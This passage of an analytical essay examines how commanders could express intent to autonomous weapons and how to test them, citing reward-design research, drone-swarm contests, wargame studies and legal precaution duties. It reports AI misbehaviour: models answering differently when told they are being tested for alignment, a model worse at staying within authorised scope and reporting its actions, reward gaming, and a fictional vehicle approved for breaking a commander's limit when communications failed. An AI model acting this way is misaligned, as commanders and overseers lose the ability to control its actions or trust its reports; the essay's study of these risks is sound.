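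Shared software can also spread a misinterpretation of an order. If one lieutenant takes "crossing" to include hospital ferries, the army has one officer's interpretation to correct, but a software update that has the same effect on a thousand weapons may lead all of them to act on it in one night. Engineers can correct all thousand weapons at once, which isn't possible with lieutenants, but only after someone has noticed the error.

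### When holding fire costs lives

Leaving a weapon free to hold fire can be dangerous if it is there to protect people, because the enemy may kill them. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) recounts that by the 1960s designers feared operators would be too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Operators of air defence systems now often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire.

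Consider a ship's defensive weapon that detects an object flying towards it. The object is either a missile that would kill 50 sailors or an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the weapon would destroy either. If there is a 90% chance that it is a missile, holding fire would lose 45 lives on average and firing would lose 20. If the chance is below 80%, holding fire loses fewer lives on average. Neither choice is a safe default, and which is better depends on how well the system can tell a missile from an airliner.

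Bode bases the analysis of air defence on three airliner shootdowns, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the two Patriot incidents of 2003. Holding fire would have saved lives in all five. But because all five are cases of firing at the wrong aircraft, they can't show how often a more hesitant system would have let a real missile through. American Patriot units successfully engaged nine enemy missiles in Iraq, some of which a more hesitant system might have let through.

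Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of the analysis of targeting because it involves no elaborate process and little time to plan. Self-defence also leaves less to decide across the seven decisions, since the attacker chooses the time and place and the class of target can be as narrow as "incoming missile". A defensive weapon like this has little need for latitude to substitute, and giving it latitude to refrain is more dangerous.

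An attack can also be a way of defending people. If refugees are sheltering on the west bank, the five bridging vehicles are a threat to them, and wrongly holding fire could let the enemy reach them. An enemy who learns what makes the weapon hold fire can create those conditions deliberately, by parking a bus among the vehicles or driving them out of sight for twenty minutes. NATO's planners consider the consequences of not attacking before they put a target on the list. A commander who lets a weapon take targets off the list has to consider those consequences before launch, because the weapon may be unable to detect who was relying on the strike.

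## Putting a commander's intent into a form a machine can follow

A commander who gives a weapon some latitude still has to write an order that software can act on. A lieutenant can work from a sentence such as "keep the crossing closed to enemy supplies until 06:00", but before software can use it, someone or something has to translate it into terms that can be compared with sensor data, such as an area, a time, a class of object or a number. The published proposals differ mainly in how much of this translation people do before launch. The table applies each proposal to the river crossing.

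| Method | What a person writes | What the machine fills in | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the end state | A score for keeping supplies from crossing before 06:00 | All the actions that might achieve it | It earns the score by means nobody wanted |
| Inverse reward design | A score, and the situations its writers had in mind | Which purposes the writers might have had | The real purpose is not among those it considers |
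| Plain-language order | An ordinary spoken or typed order | What the words refer to, and a plan | It gives a word the wrong meaning |
| Advance control directive | Approved responses to situations rehearsed in simulation | Which of those situations it is in | It mistakes a new situation for a rehearsed one |
| Purpose with constraints | An end state, priorities and limits | A plan, and trade-offs within the limits | It misreads a limit, or drops one to serve the purpose |

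### Rewarding the end state

The simplest way to fix a score that counts destroyed vehicles is to award points for stopping enemy supplies instead. Suppose the weapon gets 10 points if no enemy supplies cross before 06:00 and none for destroying vehicles. If the bridging vehicles withdraw, it earns 10 points whether it holds fire or chases them, so a small penalty for each munition used is enough to make holding fire the better choice.

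Someone still has to define "no enemy supplies cross" in terms of what a sensor can record. If the weapon earns 10 points when its own camera records no supply trucks on the west bank, it also earns them when trucks cross while the camera points elsewhere. A separate camera on a hill would fix that, but the weapon could still earn the 10 points by sinking every boat on the river, because the reward depends only on the end state. The engineers then have to add penalties for unwanted means, so they must again decide how many points the weapon should lose for sinking the ferry.

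Rewards can also produce behaviour that soldiers misunderstand. Hepworth and colleagues imagine an autonomous supply vehicle that keeps following its platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers might conclude that the vehicle has bonded with the sergeant, like a dog. The quirk is harmless in this case, but soldiers who believe the wrong explanation will mispredict what the vehicle does next.

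### Treating the written score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that whoever writes a score will get it wrong for some situations. Their software therefore treats the score as evidence of what its writers want. It considers a range of possible purposes and works out how well each one explains the score:

probability of a purpose, given the written score ∝ probability that someone with that purpose would write that score × probability of the purpose beforehand.

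The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For the middle term, the method assumes that the writers are roughly competent, meaning that they are more likely to write a score if it produces behaviour that serves their purpose well in the situations they had in mind. The score carries no information about situations they never considered.

Suppose the engineers wrote "1 point per bridging vehicle destroyed" while imagining vehicles that were about to bridge the river. The software starts by assigning equal probability to three possible purposes: destroying the vehicles for its own sake, closing the crossing, and capturing the vehicles intact. The probability of writing this score might be 0.9 for someone who wanted the vehicles destroyed, 0.9 for someone who wanted the crossing closed, and 0.01 for someone who wanted the vehicles captured. Dividing each figure by their total, 1.81, gives destruction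 and closure about 50% each and capture less than 1%. The score makes capture very unlikely but doesn't distinguish destruction from closure, because both purposes required the same behaviour in the situations the engineers imagined.

Then the vehicles withdraw, which the engineers had not anticipated. The researchers' cautious version of the software picks the action whose worst result, across the purposes that remain plausible, is least bad. Suppose pursuit is worth 5 if the commander wants the vehicles destroyed and −2 if the commander only wants the crossing closed, while holding fire is worth 0 either way. The worst result is −2 for pursuit and 0 for holding fire, so the weapon holds fire.

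The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross a map. Its designers had scored grass and dirt but had not thought of lava. The robot drove over the lava when it followed the scores literally, while the cautious version generally went around it. Liu and colleagues similarly found that language models do better when they treat an instruction as evidence.

A robot loses little by going round lava, though, and the same cautious rule can recommend an attack. Suppose the commander may also want to stop the vehicles from bridging a second river tomorrow, and that this purpose makes holding fire worth −5 and pursuit worth 5. The worst result of holding fire is now −5, so the weapon pursues. Which action counts as cautious depends on the list of purposes, and people decide what goes on that list. If none of the purposes gives any weight to the families living along the road,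 even a cautious rule will not protect them.

### Orders in plain language

Few commanders will write scores. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) wants software that translates a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into instructions for groups of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group co-sponsors the contest, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to a description of a written statement of intent.

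Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" leaves little to interpret. The other is for the craft to stay where they are and save power until new orders arrive, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It does not define a threat or specify what the craft should do once one has crossed, such as report it, withdraw or open fire. A sailor would probably know from standing rules, but a language model without those rules would fill in whatever seemed most plausible.

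Several companies in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest have tried to limit their role to translating commands. OpenAI's technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm or in targeting authority, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic's bid went further and included coordinating the fleet, but it also excluded autonomous targeting, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

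The contest covers more than translating orders. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that its five phases begin with software, and later ones call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination". Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should translate orders but not control what the drones do.

That is a sensible limit, but translation can decide more than it appears to. When a commander says "keep the crossing closed", the translator has to produce an area. A ferry a kilometre away falls outside the order if the translator marks 300 metres of bank, but inside it if the translator marks two kilometres of river. The translator therefore decides whether targeting software may consider the ferry before any such software runs.

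A separate translation step lets the commander inspect the result before launch. A map with the two-kilometre area drawn on it would show the ferry landing, and the commander could shrink the area or exclude the ferry by name. But the commander would not see that the translator had taken "enemy supplies" to include food for the town on the east bank, unless the display spelled that out. Testing is needed to find out how often language models make such mistakes.

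Under the guidance, the Orchestrator must also work with intermittent radio links and give operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". A commander who wrongly expects a recall to get through may grant more latitude than they otherwise would.

### Advance control directives

A language model fills the gaps in an order at about the time someone gives it. Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that people fill them well beforehand. Devitt's chapter is also called *Meaningful Human Command*, a phrase that Hepworth and colleagues later used for a different proposal. Devitt bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would cover times when a machine acts too fast for its commander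 to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive.

To prepare a directive, a commander works through simulated operations with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They slow the simulation down for fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people can follow each decision, and speed it up for slow operations, such as long undersea patrols. They then write down which missions they authorise, what should trigger each response, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and which behaviours are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's. In the field, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the response the team chose, and sends back a record once communications return.

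The result is closer to a very long literal order than to a short statement of intent. Devitt accepts this, noting that human subordinates want orders loose enough to interpret, while a machine's orders will have to spell out many more options. A team that thought of the ferry could solve the problem by writing a page about ferries. Otherwise, the machine may match the ferry to the nearest scenario it has, perhaps "enemy landing craft". In Devitt's example of a bad match, a sensor might identify cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

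The medical precedent is not encouraging either, as Devitt acknowledges. Patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s, and there is a good deal of evidence that these often don't affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few people can foresee them in enough detail. Battles also change quickly. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to functions people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the directive. This is a fair answer for a robot searching a tunnel for trapped miners, one of Devitt's examples, but a weaker one for a riverbank with a bus and a ferry on it. The analogy also has a moral gap because the ferry's passengers, unlike patients, have not signed the directive that affects them.

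The most useful idea Devitt borrows from medicine may be informed consent. A patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained conversations with expert doctors than after a single chat. By the same reasoning, a commander whose staff supplied only part of the relevant information has not really authorised what the machine then does. Anyone judging a proposal to give a machine latitude can therefore ask which scenarios the commander worked through and what the staff left out. Devitt argues that where letting weapons choose targets is justified, a directive should set out the justification for others to examine, but does not argue that weapons should choose targets.

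### The case for Meaningful Human Command

Devitt's directives work best when events stay within what the planners rehearsed. Hepworth and colleagues want a machine that can keep operating in situations the planners didn't rehearse, and they base their approach on mission command. A person would state the purpose, priorities and limits, and the machine would work out how to act on them.

They first argue against meaningful human control, by which they mean a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a machine and can step in. Such supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. The operator also needs time to take in the situation, which reduces the speed that makes autonomy attractive. And armies don't treat people this way, since a commander who delegates a task to a subordinate officer does not supervise each move. They draw on Australian doctrine, which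 associates command with responsibility, authority and accountability, and treats control more narrowly as concerned with how subordinates carry out orders. Their slogan is "human command, AI-supported control".

This argument is strong against constant supervision but weaker against the three-part version of control that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, because a commander could satisfy all three parts before launch and then lose the link. So part of the conflict between control and mission command comes from how Hepworth and colleagues define control.

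Hepworth and colleagues then ask which principles of mission command a machine can meet. The "Yes and No" answers in their first table come from Robert Bunker's 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army. They later revise most of these answers upwards.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
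| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders (what to achieve, but not how) | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative (acting independently within the intent) | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust stays at "No" because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommended the same principles for armed systems and put trust at the centre of them. It cites a survey in which the troops who direct air strikes thought drones were riskier than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. One-way confidence may be all a commander needs from a machine, but mission command requires officers to trust each other.

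The upgrade for shared understanding is harder to accept. Hepworth and colleagues themselves write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They support the new ratings partly with recent progress in AI but mainly with a story they wrote about a fictional vehicle. The story illustrates what they mean by disciplined initiative, but it can't show that a machine would have it, because they decided that the vehicle would succeed.

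### The casualty evacuation

In the story, a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Headquarters refuses to send an aircraft because of enemy air defences, so the commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle aloud what the evacuation has to achieve. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the partly covered route and ranks concealment above speed. The order also tells the vehicle to "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time.

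The journey then goes as follows:

1. The track is drier than expected and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and tells the commander, who agrees.
2. A fallen tree blocks the way. The available detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends the commander a message about it.
3. The message fails to get through. The vehicle sends a second one saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead.
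4. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the news and approves. The soldier reaches the field hospital.

On a one-hour drive, 5% is three minutes and the 7% detour is a little over four. Waiting by the tree for the radio to recover might well have taken longer. Most people would want the vehicle to do what it did, so the example supports the case for intent orders. The vehicle attacks no one, however, and it could turn back from a bad detour, while a weapon cannot undo a strike.

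The commander's order was ambiguous in two ways, though the example ends well. First, the commander told the vehicle to report a delay above 5% and make a recommendation, but did not tell it to wait for an answer. A vehicle that reported the detour and drove on would therefore have complied. Yet Hepworth and colleagues later treat the 5% as a limit on what the vehicle may do, calling it the "allowable limit set by the Commander", and their commander notes that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. Second, the commander did not say whether the 5% applied to each change or to their sum. With the slower driving included, the total delay may have been 9–10%.

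If 5% was a limit, the vehicle broke it to serve the purpose. Hepworth and colleagues approve, writing that losing the link called for the vehicle to relax constraints that stood in the way of the mission. A human driver might do the same. But if constraints loosen when communications fail, the enemy can choose when to give the machine more freedom by jamming the radio.

The commander's late approval does not change this, because the vehicle was already on the detour when it came. The approval shows that the vehicle's guess was correct, in a story whose writers knew the right answer. If the commander had known of an ambush on that road, a warning sent at the same point would have come too late.

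Hepworth and colleagues recognise that a real vehicle would need much more than the spoken order, because someone would have to encode the intent, the constraints and the available actions in a form software can process. They point to candidates such as JSwarm, a command language for robot swarms that takes its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. They also want the machine to confirm an order before it leaves, as the vehicle in the story does when it repeats its route and main constraints. That exchange would have been the time to ask whether the vehicle should report back or stop at 5%.

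### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano offer another proposal for combining a purpose with constraints. In 2025, they wanted immediate human approval whenever a system designates or engages a target, but their newer model, Synthesized Command and Control, relies less on such approvals. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they still included mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and decision logs that auditors could examine. A week later, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they called the rule that a human must approve every use of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong".

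One proposal is to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply throughout the operation, because a person's approval of a strike comes too late. By the time the person sees the proposed strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving fewer options to choose from. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the machine's speed.

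One approach represents the machine's behaviour as a spectrum, like that of sound. The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function works like an equaliser, preserving the low frequencies and turning the high ones up or down as conditions change.

Annett and Giordano are right to complain about late approval, but their spectrum does not get a commander much closer to a usable order. It is unclear how "keep the crossing closed" becomes a low-frequency component, or who sets the weights. The notation is also inconsistent, since S means the machine's resulting behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. Sinking the ferry would be a quick reaction that serves a slow-changing goal, so the ferry case is not a conflict between fast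 and slow. Annett and Giordano also want to use fuzzy logic to let human and machine share authority by degrees, but a weapon either fires or doesn't, so somebody would still have to choose the threshold at which it shoots.

According to the caption, influence shifts from supervision to the machine as conditions become more dynamic. Those are the conditions the commander is least likely to have foreseen when setting the weights.

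### Why written intent is still a proxy

A statement of intent is usually a better proxy than a count of destroyed vehicles, because it goes wrong in fewer situations. It is still a proxy, since a weapon can do everything in the statement and leave the commander worse off. Suppose the weapon blows craters in the approach roads on both banks at 02:30. No supplies cross before 06:00, so it has carried out the order. But at 07:00 the commander's own brigade arrives and can't cross either. Nobody had written down that the brigade was coming, probably because everyone at headquarters already knew.

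The commander could add "and leave the crossing usable by our forces afterwards". That would make the order less ambiguous, but a crossing that is usable for trucks may not be usable for tanks. A single figure in the evacuation order, 5%, was ambiguous in the same way, even though Hepworth and colleagues wrote both the order and the story around it.

More careful wording cannot help if the commander has not yet decided what to do. Inverse reward design assumes that the people who wrote the score already have a purpose, which the software can try to infer. But the commander may have had no view about the ferry at launch. The commander might have said to sink it if asked at 02:00, with an enemy convoy approaching, but to leave it alone if asked at 04:00, with families on board. Critics of intent orders object that software producing an answer at 03:00 makes the decision itself, because there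 is no purpose for it to infer.

An officer fills the gaps in an order using shared training and background knowledge, such as where the brigade is going next. A machine's designers have to replace that knowledge with training data, constraints or rehearsed scenarios, each of which is another proxy for what an officer would know.

Intent also has to be worded more carefully for a machine that plans by search than for an officer. A lieutenant told to close a crossing will probably think of a few familiar plans, most of which would suit the commander. Planning software may compare thousands and pick the one that scores highest against the written intent. It is therefore more likely than the lieutenant to find a plan that fits the wording but leaves the crossing unusable for the brigade.

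## Testing whether a machine reads intent as its commander would

Shared training helps an officer fill the gaps in an order, but the officer may still do so in a way the commander would not want. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel, reported how often this happened in four active-duty battalions. His result provides a human baseline for judging machines.

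### How often officers match their commander's intent

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into an order for four company commanders, with a statement of intent. The company commanders then took a week to write their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. They then received two reports of events that the orders did not cover. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, then saw the actual choices and judged whether they matched.

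The sixteen company commanders gave 32 responses, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53%. Shattuck's stricter count excludes six of the accepted responses, which lowers the match rate to 11 out of 32, or 34%. In three of the six, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the right answer by coincidence. In the other three, the choice was substantially different from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

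Conditions were better than they would be in combat. The officers had spent a week on the plan, and the statements of intent held enough information to deal with both events. They had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, which made no clear difference. Those who matched their commanders went back to the written intent, while those who did not generally ignored it. Some stuck to procedure after the situation had plainly changed, and some disagreed with their commander about what a term such as "delay" meant. Engineers can make software consult the statement of intent every time, but the software could still misinterpret a term such as "delay".

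The officers' match rate of about a third is too weak a basis for setting the standard a machine must meet. It comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. A match rate also counts all mismatches equally. One company commander wanted to reposition the unit when there was too little time, which would have let the enemy attack its flank. That error would count the same as a weapon misreading its order and sinking a ferry full of families.

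### Matching software to a particular person

Shattuck could ask each battalion commander for the right answer. Software tests usually need an answer that everyone accepts, but hard military decisions often have none. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in such cases (DARPA, 2022). Its first subject was military triage, in which medics decide which casualties to treat first.

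*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes how such test questions work. Each question describes a situation and offers several choices, which the researchers have labelled as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. A person's answers give the software a profile to match. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its software uses a language model to rate how strongly each option expresses the attribute, then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option nearest the profile. For example, if a medic's profile is 0.8 on favouring casualties from the medic's own unit, and one option rates 0.9 and another 0.3, the software picks the first.

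McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff. They tested four attributes:

- how much people put their own safety first;
- how much they favour their own unit;
- how much they let a patient's blame for the situation affect priority;
- how readily they leave current patients to search for more.

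Software set to match a profile did so significantly better than unadjusted software on all four. When participants had to pick a program to decide for them, they chose the matched one in 85% of cases. Yet the closeness of the match explained only about 5% of the variation in how much they trusted a program. The profiles also predicted some of what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that they capture more than how people answer questionnaires.

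This is good evidence that software can adopt one person's way of deciding, which would help at the river crossing, where two competent commanders might disagree about how long to wait for a bus to move. But a profile describes someone's general tendencies, while an order's purpose is specific to one operation. Knowing that a commander is cautious does not reveal whether "crossing" includes the ferry. The triage software also chose from a short list of options that people had written, whereas a weapon with latitude to substitute has to find its own. And people may prefer software that shares their faults, so a commander who cares too little about civilians might approve of a weapon that gives their safety too little weight.

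### Language models in wargames

Wargames come closer to decisions about force. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, all now long out of date, simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. These figures compare how often each group chose an action overall, so a model could match the experts' totals and still disagree with most teams about when to act.

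Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference to the models' results. A weapon with this fault might act on every commander's order in much the same way.

One part of the study tested something very like a statement of intent. The briefing gave three ranked priorities from the President: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers ran the models with and without them. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. An expert might also take the priorities as a reason to fire sooner, because protecting service members came first, though that seems a poor response to an instruction to avoid escalation. The human teams all had the priorities, so the study did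 not test whether people would have shifted in the same way.

More recent models have not clearly done better. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students received in four crisis exercises. The models picked the students' action in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time.

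Part of the fall comes from the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement but only one round, so it raised the first-round figures and not the second-round ones. We also don't know how often another group of students would have agreed with the original group. Without a human baseline like Shattuck's, 54% could be poor or about as good as people manage.

A single run may not reveal much about a model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Testers would need to run each situation several times and also vary its wording.

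### Good averages and rare unlawful strikes

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each conflict, one model played six invented countries, which chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The available actions included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 was the most restrained, averaging 0.9 strikes on civilian targets per conflict, or about 0.4% of all actions if every country used its full allowance. Yet 16.7% of its conflicts included at least one such strike, as did 66.7% of Llama 3.1's.

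Drinkall measured both the average harm and the worst single strike, using rough casualty estimates from past wars. Gemini 2.5's strikes on civilian or dual-use targets averaged about 18 estimated civilian casualties each, close to the estimate of 19 for bombing a port. The estimate for a hospital was 210, so a set of strikes with an average close to a port's can still include a hospital. The models played governments with no commander's order to follow, and they chose from a menu that included hospitals, so these rates do not predict how often a weapon would choose such targets.

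Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to build tests for autonomous weapons themselves. DARPA (2024) calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of ASIMOV's development. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that they did not know whether its aim was possible. Kitware holds one of ASIMOV's seven contracts and helped to build REBAR, a DARPA-funded test framework.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. Changing only the ranking of the targets changed the drone's route, so it responded to its user's priorities in at least a basic way. The researchers generated 215 set-ups with different approaches, hiding places and numbers of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it did not reliably avoid marking targets near civilian bystanders,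 even in easy set-ups, and the researchers concluded that it should stay out of areas where civilians are likely.

REBAR exposed this failure because it scores each behaviour separately. Its combined scores are easier to misread. A combined score is the difficulty of the easiest check that the drone passed, and a failed check lowers a separate confidence figure instead. In the researchers' example, a drone that passes checks of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easier check, its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50%, so someone who looked only at the score would choose a drone that failed a check over one that passed both.

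A simple agreement rate can mislead in the same direction. Suppose two weapons each face 1,000 test situations at the river, and the commander has said what to do in each.

| Result | Weapon A | Weapon B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the commander | 970 | 990 |
| Holds fire when it should strike | 30 | 6 |
| Strikes civilians unlawfully | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 99% |
| Total cost, at 1 per wrong hold and 100 per unlawful strike | 30 | 406 |

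Weapon B scores higher on agreement but is far more dangerous. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but B is worse whenever an unlawful strike counts for more than six wrong holds. Someone has to choose that ratio, and the right choice depends partly on whether anyone is relying on the strike for protection.

Rare errors also take many tests to find. If a weapon strikes unlawfully in one situation out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 tests will reveal no unlawful strikes (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 situations with no unlawful strikes. If testers saw no unlawful strikes in 32 situations, the number in Shattuck's study, they could rule out only rates above roughly 9% at the same confidence level.

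### Behaviour outside the test

Even thousands of passed tests may mislead if the software behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The factor with the largest effect on most models also changed, from the probability of success (17 of the 20 models) to civilian casualties (12 of the 20).

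Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and such a blunt sentence may just have indicated which answer people wanted. But a weapons test can also contain hints, such as the same terrain every time. If a weapon relies on a language model, testers should run the same situations with and without such hints and compare the results.

Software can also exceed its authority. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns in internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorised scope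 and one on reporting the actions it had taken (both described in Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

Astra was meant for ChatGPT and a programming tool, not for weapons, but both faults would matter at the river. A weapon that exceeded its scope could treat permission to hold back as permission to do something else instead, and a commander who was out of contact might learn of it only from the weapon's own report. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but a newer model can evidently be worse than the last one at staying within its authority, so each new version of a weapon's software should have to pass the tests again.

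Good behaviour learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas did carry over, and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

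This gives supporters of intent orders some encouragement, because it suggests that learning the reasons for an action may prepare software for new situations better than practice on similar cases. But the evidence comes from testing a language model on ethical dilemmas, not a weapon in combat. Jack Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

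### What a pass would have to show

Nobody appears to have published a version of Shattuck's experiment with a machine in the company commander's place. It should be possible to run one:

1. The commander who will use the weapon writes the order.
2. People who did not build or train the weapon invent events that the order does not cover, and keep them from the engineers.
3. The commander writes down the right response to each event before seeing the weapon's.
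4. Someone else compares the answers, since Shattuck's battalion commanders let three substantially different ones pass.

Officers who work for the commander should face the same events, to provide a human score for comparison. The commander should also answer some of the questions again a few weeks later. If the commander's two sets of answers agree only 80% of the time, nobody should expect a weapon to match the commander's answers much more often than that.

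A weapon could still score highly by following a typical commander instead of its own. To check, testers can find events on which two commanders disagree and give the weapon each commander's order in turn. Its response should change when the commanders' answers do. Testers can also change one fact at a time to find right answers reached by luck. If the enemy's supply column turns back, a weapon ordered to keep the crossing closed should be less likely to strike. Changing the colour of the vehicles should not affect its response.

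The test should also include people playing the enemy. Triage questions and wargame briefings describe the situation to the software, but a weapon has to infer it from sensors that an enemy can fool. The people playing the enemy could read the order and then stage events that make the weapon hold fire, or disguise a civilian ferry as a landing craft. Some of this testing has to happen outdoors with real equipment because simulation, as Diller and colleagues acknowledge, cannot measure a system's physical resistance to manipulation.

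A commander might answer thirty such questions in a day, but not the 3,000 needed to rule out rare unlawful strikes. Testers therefore need a second, much larger test in simulation. It would count only strikes that no commander could lawfully want, such as a deliberate attack on a bus full of civilians, so the commander would not have to mark the results. But 3,000 variations on a bus beside a bridge would not be independent situations. REBAR's 215 set-ups, for example, came from varying only four features of a scene.

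Both tests are easier for a weapon that may decline to attack a listed target but may not choose a different one, because testers have its full target list. They still don't have a list of everything that might mislead it. A weapon that may substitute targets could handle every vehicle in the tests correctly and still misjudge the ferry.

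## Checking an intent order against the legal duty of precaution

A weapon could pass every test of whether it follows its commander's intent and still be unlawful to use. The tests compare the weapon's choices with a person's, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I concerns what people do to protect civilians before and during an attack. A good test score is therefore not enough to show that a commander who gives the weapon latitude has met the duty of precaution.

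### Who has to take the precautions

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It then requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Further paragraphs require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful, to warn civilians if circumstances permit, and to pick the least dangerous of several objectives that offer a similar advantage.

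The United States never ratified the Protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, pairs each of these duties with a rule of customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks.

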